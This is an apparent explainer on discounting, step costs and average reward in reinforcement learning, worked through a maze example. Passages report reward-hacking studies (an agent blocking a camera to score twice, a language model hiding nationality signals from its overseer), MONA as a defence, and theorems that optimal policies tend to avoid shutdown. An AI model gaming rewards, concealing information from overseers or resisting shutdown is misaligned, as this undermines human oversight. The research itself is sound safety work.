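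The axioms give little support to common practice. Pitis remarks that the reasons for using a fixed γ have historically been practical. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish a discount factor that belongs to the task, such as an actual interest rate or risk of breakdown, from an "artificial" one that designers add to keep sums finite or make learning easier. The axioms justify the first kind if the rate is constant, but they give no reason to think that a number chosen for convenience matches anyone's preferences.

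In a maze with one exit and reliable moves, every γ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same routes. With two exits, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.88 to speed up learning also makes the near exit the better one. Changing the length of a step can have the same effect. If engineers halve it, so that the exits are 8 and 20 steps away, the switching point moves from 0.891 to 0.944, and a robot that keeps γ = 0.9 goes to the near exit. Pitis also notes this sensitivity and adds that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady endless income by more than 10%. Designers can treat γ purely as a training setting and judge the result by some other measure, but then they need to check that the discounted reward and that measure favour the same behaviour.

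### Training an agent not to look ahead

Some designers deliberately make an agent short-sighted to prevent **reward hacking**, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting the gap. The first step leads to reward only through the second, so an agent that gives no weight to later rewards has no reason to take it.

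Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training adjusts each action to raise the reward on that step plus the rewards that follow. MONA adjusts it to raise only

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. As far as optimisation is concerned, γ is 0. In the maze, where the three openings tie at γ = 0, an overseer who knows the map could approve of the short corridor, and the robot would learn to take it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under the best policy, the short-sighted agent acts optimally.

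However small γ is, a large enough later payoff can make a delayed hack worthwhile, unless γ is exactly 0, in which case later payoffs have no influence. At γ = 0.5, for example, an exit on step 10 must be worth more than 64 to beat an exit worth 1 on step 4.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Camera Dropbox, a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then score twice. For the approval, they used the value function of a policy that pushes in just one box.

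Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives exact figures from Farquhar and colleagues' published data. With ordinary training at γ = 1, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from an agent that always hacked, the agent unlearned the hack, so MONA must do more than keep the agent from discovering it.

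This is good evidence that the incentive disappears, but the overseer in the experiment had perfect knowledge of the right behaviour. Heath replaced that overseer with a classifier trained on examples. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have had too little training. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

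The approval must also be based on predicting an action's consequences, not on observing them. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications, then accepted or rejected them using only its summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Each decision earned +1 if it matched the rewarded one and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded this because the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. MONA levelled off at about 0.4. When the approval instead came from letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the outcome, the model again hid signals of nationality in its summaries.

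The designers wanted the lower score in the loan task, but it would be a loss in other tasks, because a MONA agent learns to plan ahead only as far as its overseer can see the point of the plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of the move beforehand, so a MONA agent would have had difficulty producing it. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, including misleading the overseer about the action under review. Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring first.

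## Undiscounted reward with a cost for each step

A designer who wants the robot to hurry can also leave γ at 1 and charge for time directly, using the step cost of 1 per step. A run of T steps then returns −T, so a policy's value is minus the average number of steps it takes. If every move succeeds,

V* = −d

where d is again the length of the shortest route. At the start of the maze, Q* is −4 for the short corridor, −6 for the alcove and −10 for the long corridor. The robot that picks an opening at random and the one that enters the alcove 99 times in 100, which both had perfect scores under undiscounted goal reward, now have values of −8 and −202.

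The argument for this formulation is that designers use the reward to tell the robot what to achieve. If arriving soon is part of the aim, it belongs in the reward rather than in the discount factor, which also has to keep sums finite and make learning manageable. The values are easy to check because they are step counts. Halving the length of a step doubles the total penalty for every route but doesn't change their ranking. The formulation also considers only the average arrival time and ignores the spread, which is right for a firm that pays for its robots by the hour. A coin toss between the two corridors is worth −7, the same as a corridor that always takes 7 steps, whereas the discounted robot preferred the coin toss.

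### Stochastic shortest paths

The **stochastic shortest path problem** is to minimise the expected cost of reaching a destination. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, trace it to a 1962 paper by Eaton and Zadeh on intercepting a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Later authors called it the first passage problem or transient programming, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added the name used here.

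Their model is an MDP with finitely many states. One state is a destination, which the agent never leaves and where the cost is zero. Every action in the other states has a cost, which may be positive or negative, and the agent tries to minimise the expected total cost. They assume that at least one policy is proper, and that every improper policy has an infinite cost from at least one starting state.

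If the agent also has finitely many actions, these assumptions give guarantees almost as strong as those for discounted problems. The optimal values are the only solution of Bellman's equation, which requires each state's value to equal the highest expected sum of the next reward and the next state's value that any action gives. Value iteration converges to them from any starting values. A policy that always takes an action with the highest Q* is optimal and is sure to reach a terminal state.

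The assumption about infinite cost rules out the robot that loops for ever while its Q* values are correct. Suppose a robot always picks an action attaining the best sum in some solution of Bellman's equation. For any number of steps n, the value of its starting state then equals its expected reward over those steps plus the expected value of the state it has reached. With finitely many states, the expected value of the state reached stays within fixed bounds, so the expected reward cannot fall without limit. Under an improper policy, it would fall without limit from some state. The robot's policy must therefore be proper, which means that the expected value of the state reached shrinks to zero and the solution gives the policy's true returns. The equalizing condition, which had to be checked separately for goal reward, now holds automatically.

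In the maze, a cost of 1 per step gives endless looping an infinite total cost, so the assumption holds. Suppose value iteration again begins with a value of 5 at the start and the alcove, and 0 everywhere else. The two values of 5, which never changed under undiscounted goal reward, now fall by 1 each round, and both are correct after ten rounds. The error shrinks by a fixed amount each round rather than a fixed fraction, so starting values of a million would take about a million rounds to correct. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis can guarantee the faster convergence, by a fixed fraction, only when all policies are proper. All policies are proper in a discounted problem once a chance of breakdown replaces the discount factor, because the robot is then certain to stop eventually, whatever it does. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) accordingly treats the discounted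 MDP as a special case of the stochastic shortest path problem.

Individual steps may still give the robot positive reward, as long as the total reward around any loop is negative. If stepping into the alcove gave a reward of 0.5 and stepping out gave −1, each lap would total −0.5 and the guarantees would hold. If stepping in gave 1, each lap would total zero and the guarantees would fail. The step cost satisfies this assumption because endless laps add up to an unlimited penalty, which violates the assumption behind Lee and Ryu's convergence proofs.

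### Free loops

Under goal reward, each lap of the alcove has a reward of 0, so the maze violates the assumption. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example that is nearly the same maze, in which moving between two states gives a reward of 0 and one of the states has an exit with a reward of 1. Any shared value of at least 1 for the two states then satisfies Bellman's equation, so 1, 5 and 5,000 are all solutions.

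Some designers have good reason to give actions no cost. Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011), in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, describe engineers planning the shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The engineers want the highest probability of a safe shutdown, and they would find it hard to assign a cost to moving a control rod or to failing. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else avoids both estimates, but it also lets the controller insert and raise the rods forever without penalty.

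Kolobov and colleagues consider only policies that are sure to reach the goal. This restriction can remove ties, but it can also change the best achievable total. Suppose that steps in the maze cost 0 but leaving through the exit costs 1. The optimal policy then loops forever and costs 0, while the best proper policy costs 1. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, proves that when no cost is negative, these two optima are the smallest and largest solutions of Bellman's equation within a suitable class of functions, and that value iteration may approach either one. In this maze, cost estimates that begin at 0 never change, whereas estimates that begin at 5 for the start and the alcove fall to 1. Kolobov and colleagues' algorithm handles this by finding groups of states that the actions currently rated best never leave, and lowering the values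 of those states until the resulting policy reaches the goal.

Adding a small cost to every step is simpler. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) uses this method and credits it to Bertsekas and Yu. Any positive cost per step makes the total cost of endless looping infinite, and proper policies remain proper. If the exit gives a reward of 1 and each step costs 0.01, as in brycechen1849's answer to the textbook exercise, the short corridor returns 0.96 and the long one 0.90. If the robot has to reach a single exit, the best route is the same whether each step costs 0.01 or 1.

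### With discounting, goal reward and step cost agree

Goal reward and step cost give different instructions at γ = 1, but for any γ strictly between 0 and 1 they rank all policies identically. Consider a run that enters the exit on step T. Under goal reward it returns g = γ^(T−1). Under step cost it returns

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

Since γ^T is γ times g, this equals

−1/(1 − γ) + [γ/(1 − γ)] × g

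The same formula covers a run that never ends, for which g is 0 and the discounted charges add up to 1/(1 − γ). The step-cost return is therefore the goal-reward return multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Averaging preserves this relation, and a policy's value is its average return, so the formula also converts the value of any policy, including a stochastic one. The better of two policies under goal reward is therefore also better under step cost.

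| γ | Goal reward: short route, long route | Step cost: short route, long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.729, 0.387 | −3.44, −6.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.970, 0.914 | −3.94, −9.56 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | −4, −10 |

At γ = 0.9 the conversion is −10 + 9g, and at γ = 0.99 it is −100 + 99g. As γ rises, the gap between the two routes' returns under goal reward shrinks, but the multiplier on g grows fast enough that their returns under step cost still differ. At γ = 1 the gap under goal reward is zero and the multiplier is infinite, so the conversion no longer exists.

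Adding a discount to a step cost therefore produces the same preferences as a discounted goal reward. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) shows that the best plan under an undiscounted step cost is certain to reach the goal if any plan is. It also shows that under a discounted step cost or a discounted goal reward, the best plan may take a route that risks never reaching the goal, even when another plan is certain to reach it.

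The equivalence assumes that the step penalties stop only when the robot reaches the goal. If a pit beside the junction also ended the run, a robot that received −1 per step would jump in for a total of −1 instead of walking out for −4. Under goal reward, the pit would be worth nothing.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Programmers often shift or rescale rewards for convenience. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is harmless because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. In a task that ends, longer runs collect c more often. If the robot in the maze receives c on every step, plus the usual 1 for reaching the exit, a run of T steps returns

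γ^(T−1) + c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ) + γ^(T−1) × [1 − cγ/(1 − γ)]

Only the last term depends on T. Shorter runs are better if the bracket is positive, while longer runs are better if it is negative, and never leaving is then best. The bracket changes sign at c = (1 − γ)/γ, about 0.11 at γ = 0.9.

The effect is easiest to see from the cell beside the exit, if the robot is also allowed to stand still there. With c = 0.2, leaving at once earns 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, while standing still forever earns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so it is optimal never to leave. In the original maze, where the robot cannot stand still, the loop is worth 2, the long corridor 1.69 and the short corridor 1.42, which reverses the intended order. With c = 0.1, the intended order is restored.

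The closer γ is to 1, the smaller the constant needed to make staying for ever the best choice. At γ = 0.99, anything above about 0.0101 is enough. At γ = 1 the return is 1 + cT, so any positive constant makes it best to stay for ever, while any negative constant acts as a step cost. Undiscounted goal reward has c = 0, which is the boundary between these two cases, so all its routes tie.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect from a survival bonus in a game of Pacman. The player earned 10 points for winning by eating all the food, lost 10 if the ghost caught it, and earned 1 for each piece of food. After 2,500 training episodes of Q-learning, it won 98.4% of 1,000 test games. When it also earned 1 point for surviving each move, it won 12.9%. Zhai and colleagues explain that it concentrated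 on dodging the ghost and neglected the food until it was caught. The win rate with the bonus was still rising, from 7.7% after 2,000 episodes, so slow learning may account for part of the difference.

Shifting the rewards by c changes the ranking in these cases because the reward after the end stays at 0. If the robot kept receiving c at every step after it left, every run would again gain c/(1 − γ), and the ranking would be the same as before the shift.

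*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) applies the same reasoning to an agent's own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run exactly. The probabilities that AIXI's model of the world assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing further. They prove that, for an agent maximising expected reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0.

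Martin and colleagues then consider an agent that knows its environment exactly. If its rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above 0, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best, even though the differences between the other rewards stay the same. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to die would be difficult. A designer can also remove the dependence on the reward range by specifying the reward for termination explicitly.

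### What the goal is worth, and what failure costs

If the robot receives a penalty of 1 per step and no reward at the exit, its only incentive is to stop the penalties. If it can switch itself off at the junction without a penalty, it should, since a return of 0 is better than −4. In that case, the designer has to add a reward for reaching the exit. If that reward is B and the penalty per step is p, a reliable route of T steps returns B − pT, so it is worth taking only if T is less than B/p.

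In the two-exit maze, the near exit returns 1 − 4p and the far one 2 − 10p. These are equal when p is 1/6, and the robot should go to the far exit if p is lower. The designer therefore still has to decide how much delay a larger reward justifies, as with γ, but that delay now depends on the difference between the rewards instead of their ratio. At a step cost of 0.1, going from a reward of 1 to 2 justifies up to 10 extra steps, and going from 10 to 20 justifies up to 100. At γ = 0.9, doubling the reward justifies at most 6 extra steps in both cases. A step cost suits problems where time costs money at a steady rate, such as wages or rent, whereas a discount suits those where the reward loses a fixed fraction of its value with each step of delay.

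A more serious difficulty arises when no policy is certain to reach the goal. Suppose each corridor contains a trap that holds the robot forever, and the robot is caught with probability 0.002 in the short corridor and 0.001 in the long one. A trapped robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step without end. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, even if the traps catch only one robot in a billion, so the criterion cannot rank one policy above another.

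*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) offers two replies. One is to give failure a finite penalty. In the paper's example, a person remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get there in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice. In the maze, the long corridor takes 6 more steps and halves the risk, so it becomes the better route once the penalty for failure exceeds about 6,000 steps.

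If this penalty applies only in states from which the goal is out of reach, a state with a slim chance of success can have a higher expected cost than a state with none, because the agent incurs the step costs of the attempt and will probably incur the penalty too. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state by taking the penalty.

Their other approach is for cases where no finite penalty for failure seems acceptable, such as the death of a climber on Everest. They find the policies with the highest probability of success, then choose the one with the lowest expected cost. They prove that a large enough penalty for failure leads to the same choice. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, uses a similar rule that averages cost over only the runs that reach the goal. In his example, one action succeeds 95% of the time at an expected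 cost of 1.1, and another succeeds 5% of the time but gives the agent a reward of 1 at the outset, for an expected cost of −0.9. Minimising the expected total cost selects the second action, while his rule selects the first.

Ranking policies first by their probability of success brings back the main weakness of undiscounted goal reward, because any gain in that probability outweighs any delay. The step cost then only decides between policies that are equally likely to succeed. That is enough in the original maze, but a delivery firm would do better to set a penalty for failure that can be weighed against delay.

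### Robots trained at −1 per step

Many robotics engineers avoid a constant reward of −1 because it gives a robot no sign that it is getting closer to the goal. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether that concern is justified. In their main simulation, an arm with two joints had to move its fingertip to a randomly placed target, which was large in the easy version and small in the hard one. They compared three rewards:

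- a *guiding* reward, which was minus the distance to the target, or +1 when the fingertip was inside it
- a *contact* reward, which was +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere
- a *minimum-time* reward, which was −1 on every step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped

Episodes lasted a fixed 1,000 steps under the first two rewards and ended on success under the third. If a minimum-time run reached its time limit, the arm moved to a new starting position, but the target stayed in place and the step penalties continued to accumulate. Resetting could also incur a penalty. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that timed out three times and succeeded 25 steps into its fourth attempt would have a return of −385. Because penalties continue after a timeout, the arm can't limit its losses by waiting for the time limit. In the maze, a 9-step limit that ended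 the run would give looping a return of −9, the same as a failed attempt through the long corridor.

Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents on each reward with the same algorithm and settings, and tested every final policy on 500 episodes. The minimum-time agents learned more slowly and less evenly than the others, although Koenig and Simmons had proved that step penalties make some search problems easier. But their final policies reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version and about twice as fast in the hard one, and stayed inside it for longer. In the easy version they scored as well on the guiding reward as the agents trained on it, and in the hard version they scored better.

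The method also worked on four real robots, two arms and two small wheeled machines, which learned from camera images in 60,000 to 160,000 steps. Vasan and colleagues ran each robot five times. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than those trained with a guiding reward. The researchers also found that success depended on how often an untrained agent reached the target by chance, and they chose time limits that let it do so at least about ten times in 20,000 steps.

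These results are good evidence that a constant reward of −1 per step can work in practice, but they do not isolate the effect of the step cost. The minimum-time task also ended on success and required the fingertip to come nearly to rest, which may explain why those agents stayed on the target longer. None of the three tasks used plain goal reward, which gives a single +1 at the goal and then ends the episode.

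Vasan and colleagues define the task by its undiscounted total and plot undiscounted returns, but their learning algorithm also used γ = 0.99. At that discount factor, the penalties can never add up to more than 100, and taking 400 steps instead of 300 adds only about 3 to the total. By the conversion above, a single discounted reward of +1 on success, with the same rule for ending the episode and no penalty for resets, would have ranked every policy in the same order.

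## Average reward for tasks that never end

The runs so far could all end at an exit. Continuing tasks, such as routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature in a data centre, have no natural end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) give these examples in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* and argue that researchers should rethink their habit of discounting in such tasks.

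The undiscounted total fails here because it is usually infinite. A controller that earns 1 every four steps and a controller that earns 1 every ten steps both reach an infinite total, although the first is plainly better. Discounting would make both totals finite, but one can also compare the rates at which reward comes in. The **average reward** of a policy π is

r(π) = lim (1/n) × (E[R₁] + E[R₂] + … + E[Rₙ]) as n → ∞

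where each E[R] is the expected reward on that step under π. Every step has the same weight, however late it comes, and the two controllers score 1/4 and 1/10.

Ronald Howard studied the average-reward criterion for MDPs in 1960. Schwartz brought it into reinforcement learning in 1993 with the R-learning algorithm, and Mahadevan's *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (1996) surveyed the methods that followed.

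A policy's average reward can depend on where the agent starts. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, gives the example of two loops, one with a reward of 1 on every step and the other with −1. A policy that stays in the loop where it starts has an average reward of either 1 or −1, depending on the loop. Most of the theory rules this out by assuming that a policy's long-run behaviour is the same from every starting state.

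### The maze, run once and restarted

In the original maze with goal reward, a robot that escapes collects 1 and then nothing, so its average over n steps is 1/n, which approaches 0 as n grows. A robot that circles through the alcove forever also averages 0. Average reward therefore cannot distinguish escaping from circling forever, which even the undiscounted total could do. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the same happens in any task that is sure to end in a terminal state without further reward. With a cost of 1 per step, looping averages −1 and escaping averages 0, but fast and slow escapes still tie. Finer criteria can separate policies with equal averages, though Mahadevan found that none of the algorithms he surveyed could reliably do so.

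Now suppose that the step into the exit still earns 1 but puts the robot back at the start, so that the task continues. The short corridor earns 1/4 per step, the long one 1/10 and endless looping 0. Speed matters without any discount, because a slow escape delays all the later ones. (Dewanto and Gallagher's version of restarting takes a step of its own, which would make the figures 1/5 and 1/11.)

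When a policy involves chance, its average reward in the restarted maze is 1 divided by the average length of a run. A robot that chooses between the corridors by tossing a coin earns 1/7 per step, because two typical runs take 14 steps in total and earn 2. The robot that picks an opening at random earns 1/8, and the one that enters the alcove 99 times in 100 earns 1/202. The ranking is therefore the same as under the undiscounted step cost, which also depended only on the average number of steps.

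Average-reward algorithms such as R-learning estimate the average reward per step and subtract it from every reward. An action's value is then the reward it leads to, minus what the robot would have earned at the average rate in the same time. If the robot normally takes the short corridor, its average is 1/4. Up to the next escape, the short corridor is worth 1 − 4/4 = 0, the alcove followed by the short corridor 1 − 6/4 = −0.5, and the long corridor 1 − 10/4 = −1.5. Each extra step lowers the value by 1/4, the average reward the robot could have earned in that time. The average therefore acts as a step penalty, but the task determines its size, so the designer does not have to choose it.

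This also determines how long the robot should wait for a larger reward. In the maze with two exits, the robot earns 1 every 4 steps from the near exit or 2 every 10 steps from the far one. Over 20 steps that adds up to 5 from the near exit and 4 from the far one, so the robot should take the near exit. If it ran the maze only once, it should take the far exit at γ = 0.9 or at a step cost of 0.1.

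Restarting changes the task, so it needs its own justification. It suits a delivery robot with another parcel waiting, because the robot can't spend the same time on the next delivery. A spacecraft with a single attempt at landing has no next run, so maximising its landings per hour would make little sense.

### The argument against discounting in continuing tasks

The usual definition of an optimal policy compares policies state by state. Naik and colleagues object that this gives only a partial order, since one policy may be better than another from some states and worse from others. This isn't a problem if the agent can represent every policy, because at least one of them is always optimal.

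Large problems have too many states to list an action for each in a table, so engineers use function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. The formula usually cannot represent every policy, and it may be unable to represent the one that is best from every state. Suppose two junctions look identical to a robot's camera, but the quick way out is left at the first and right at the second. If the robot must act the same way at both, going left is better from the first junction and going right is better from the second, so neither policy is best from both. Naik and colleagues argue that in such cases there is no "best representable policy" for the agent to look for, and that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimisation problem.

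To make it one, the designer needs a single number for each policy. A natural candidate is a weighted average of the discounted values, and a natural weight for a state is the share of time that the agent spends there in the long run. If d(s) is that share under policy π, and V(s) is the discounted value of s under π, then for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1

(1 − γ) Σₛ d(s) V(s) = r(π)

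This is because an agent whose state is drawn from d has the same distribution over states on every later step. Its expected reward is therefore r(π) on each step, and discounting a constant reward of r(π) gives r(π)/(1 − γ). In the restarted maze, a robot that always takes the short corridor spends a quarter of its time in each of four places. At γ = 0.9, the values of these places are about 2.12, 2.36, 2.62 and 2.91, which average 2.5. At γ = 0.5, they are about 0.13, 0.27, 0.53 and 1.07, which average 0.5. Multiplying either average by 1 − γ gives r(π) = 0.25.

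This objective is therefore equivalent to the average reward, and the discount factor has no effect on it. Common discounted algorithms, however, can fail to maximise the average reward, depending on γ. Q-learning, for instance, picks the action with the highest discounted value in the current state and ignores how that choice changes where the agent will spend its time.

Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an MDP that has a single choice. In state 0, going left earns 1 immediately, while going right earns 2 after five steps. Suppose that both loops take five steps to return to state 0. Left then averages 1/5 per step and right 2/5, so right is twice as good. The discounted values at state 0 are

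left: 1/(1 − γ⁵)  right: 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

These are equal when 2γ⁴ = 1, or γ ≈ 0.841. Below that, an agent that picks the higher value goes left every time and earns half the reward it could. At γ = 0.5, going left from state 0 is worth 1.03 and going right is worth 0.13. But the average value over the states in each loop is 0.4 for left and 0.8 for right, because an agent in the right-hand loop spends some of its time close to the reward of 2.

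*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives a similar example with loops of different lengths. A robot can repeat a printing loop that averages 1 per step or a longer mail loop that averages 2, and a discounted agent chooses the printing loop whenever γ is below about 0.803. In each of these examples, a high enough γ makes the agent choose the loop with the higher average reward, but no single value below 1 is high enough for every such problem. If both loops in the two-choice problem took 70 steps, with the reward of 2 on the last, an agent with γ = 0.99 would still go left.

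One reply to the objection that discounting defines no optimisation problem is for the designer to fix a distribution over starting states and maximise the expected discounted return from there. Each policy then has a single value, so the agent can compare any two. Dewanto and Gallagher describe this expected return as the objective of discounted policy gradient methods.

Naik and colleagues reject this objective for continuing tasks because it gives too much importance to the early part of an agent's life, and the agent may never see its starting states again. Other fixed weights on the states have a similar problem. Under them, the agent must maximise short-term reward from states that someone specifies separately, which amounts to judging it on a different MDP with a different start.

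The answer is persuasive about the data centre, where the first hour of operation deserves no special weight because the system will run for years. But even on this answer, discounting from a fixed start is an optimisation problem, so the paper's title is too strong. The remaining dispute is whether the designer cares about that problem. In the original maze, every run begins at the same junction, so it is sensible to maximise the value of the start. Average reward also has the weakness that it ignores any initial delay, even one of a million steps. And if the environment has separate parts, like Naik's two loops, a policy's average can differ from one starting state to another, so policies may again be only partially ordered.

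### Learning with the average subtracted

Average-reward algorithms have developed more slowly than discounted ones. R-learning was introduced without a proof that it converges. RVI Q-learning, published in 2001, had a proof, but users had to choose reference states and actions whose estimated values stood in for the average reward, and learning could be very slow if the agent seldom visited them. Naik's thesis presents a method, developed with Yi Wan and Richard Sutton, that converges without such a reference. The method updates its estimate of the average reward using the same prediction errors that correct the action values.

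The authors then carried the idea back to discounted learning. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a decomposition that goes back to Blackwell in 1962:

V(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + the differential value of s + an error that vanishes as γ → 1

The differential value is the expected total of the rewards from s onwards after subtracting the average from each. The first term is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect which action is best, but it can be very large. At γ = 0.99, the four places on the restarted short route have values of about 24.62, 24.87, 25.12 and 25.38. The offset of 25 makes up nearly all of each value, and a learner has to estimate it separately for every state before the small differences can guide its choices.

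Reward centering removes the offset by keeping a running estimate of the average reward and subtracting it from each reward. Naik and colleagues tested this with Q-learning on a queueing problem, in which an agent decides, based on how many servers are free, whether to accept or reject jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8. Without centering, the typical size of the learned values rose from 4.78 at γ = 0.5 to 1,434 at γ = 0.999, and performance fell at high discount factors. With centering, the values stayed between 0.12 and 0.51, and performance kept improving up to γ = 1 across a wide range of settings. When they added a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward, ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently depending on the constant, while the centered learner hardly changed.

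Reward centering is unsafe for tasks that end, because adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. If every step gives a reward of −1, for instance, centering turns every reward into 0, and the routes tie again.

Later tests broadly support centering. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) applied it to neural-network learners and reported that it raised reward per step by an average of 10.76% in one comparison on simulated robots. But *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) found that even with centering, performance fell in some tasks when γ was large, so removing the offset evidently does not solve every problem of looking far ahead.

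Other recent work deals with actions that take different lengths of time. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, prove that RVI Q-learning converges for such problems with finitely many states and actions, provided the agent can travel between all the states that matter in the long run. Taking the ordinary mean of each action's reward rate can overstate the average reward. If the restarted maze treats each corridor as one long action, the coin-tossing robot sees rates of 1/4 and 1/10 equally often. Their ordinary mean is 0.175, but the robot earns their harmonic mean, 1/7, or about 0.143. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) bases a learning method on the harmonic mean. The theory is still less complete than for discounted reward, and *Statistical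 Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many basic statistical questions about average reward remain open.

### Where average-optimal agents end up

Because the average depends only on where an agent settles in the long run, it favours parts of the environment that offer many places to settle. Suppose one door at a junction leads straight to an "off" state that the agent can never leave, and another leads through a hallway to three rooms, where the agent can stay forever in any one of them. Unlike the maze's exit, the off state can keep giving the agent a reward. If someone assigns four different rewards at random to the off state and the three rooms, one of the rooms gets the highest reward three times out of four. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this. When one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy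 of another, and neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The paper concludes that policies with the highest average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments, since an agent that is shut down can no longer reach any other outcome.

The tendency depends on γ. At γ = 0 only the next state's reward matters, so with independent random rewards the off state and the hallway are equally likely to be the better choice. For other discount factors, Turner and colleagues prove a similar result only under a stricter symmetry, in which one choice offers a step-by-step copy of everything the other offers. The junction would meet that condition if the off state also lay behind a hallway. They also define power as how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible reward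 functions, and prove that it changes continuously as γ approaches 1. They conjecture but do not prove that optimal policies at γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite MDPs and count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards with a purpose and trained agents are rarely optimal. The theorems therefore show which behaviour most reward functions favour, but not how likely a particular trained system is to resist being switched off.

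## Discount factors close to one as a way to break ties

In the maze with two exits, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the robot prefer the shorter of two routes with the same reward. It also sets how much reward the robot will give up to arrive sooner. Some designers care about total reward and have no interest rate or risk of breakdown to model, so they want discounting only to break ties between policies with the same total reward. They can do this by setting γ so close to 1 that discounting never outweighs a difference in total reward.

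David Blackwell made this idea precise in 1962. A policy is **Blackwell optimal** if it is optimal for every discount factor γ from some threshold below 1 up to, but not including, 1. In the original maze, always taking the short corridor is Blackwell optimal because it is the best policy for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. If the long corridor leads to an exit worth 2, going there is best for every γ above 0.891, so that policy is Blackwell optimal. If both exits are worth 1, going to the near one is Blackwell optimal. The definition doesn't depend on a particular discount factor, so the designer doesn't have to justify one.

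### Why such a policy exists

In a finite MDP, some policy stays optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) sets out the standard proof, which rules out the possibility that the best policy keeps switching as γ approaches 1.

Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under some policy and r the expected reward in each state. The values satisfy the linear equations V = r + γPV. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving such equations, gives each value as a ratio of two determinants, both of which are polynomials in γ. In the restarted maze, for example, the start has value γ³/(1 − γ⁴) for a robot that always takes the short corridor.

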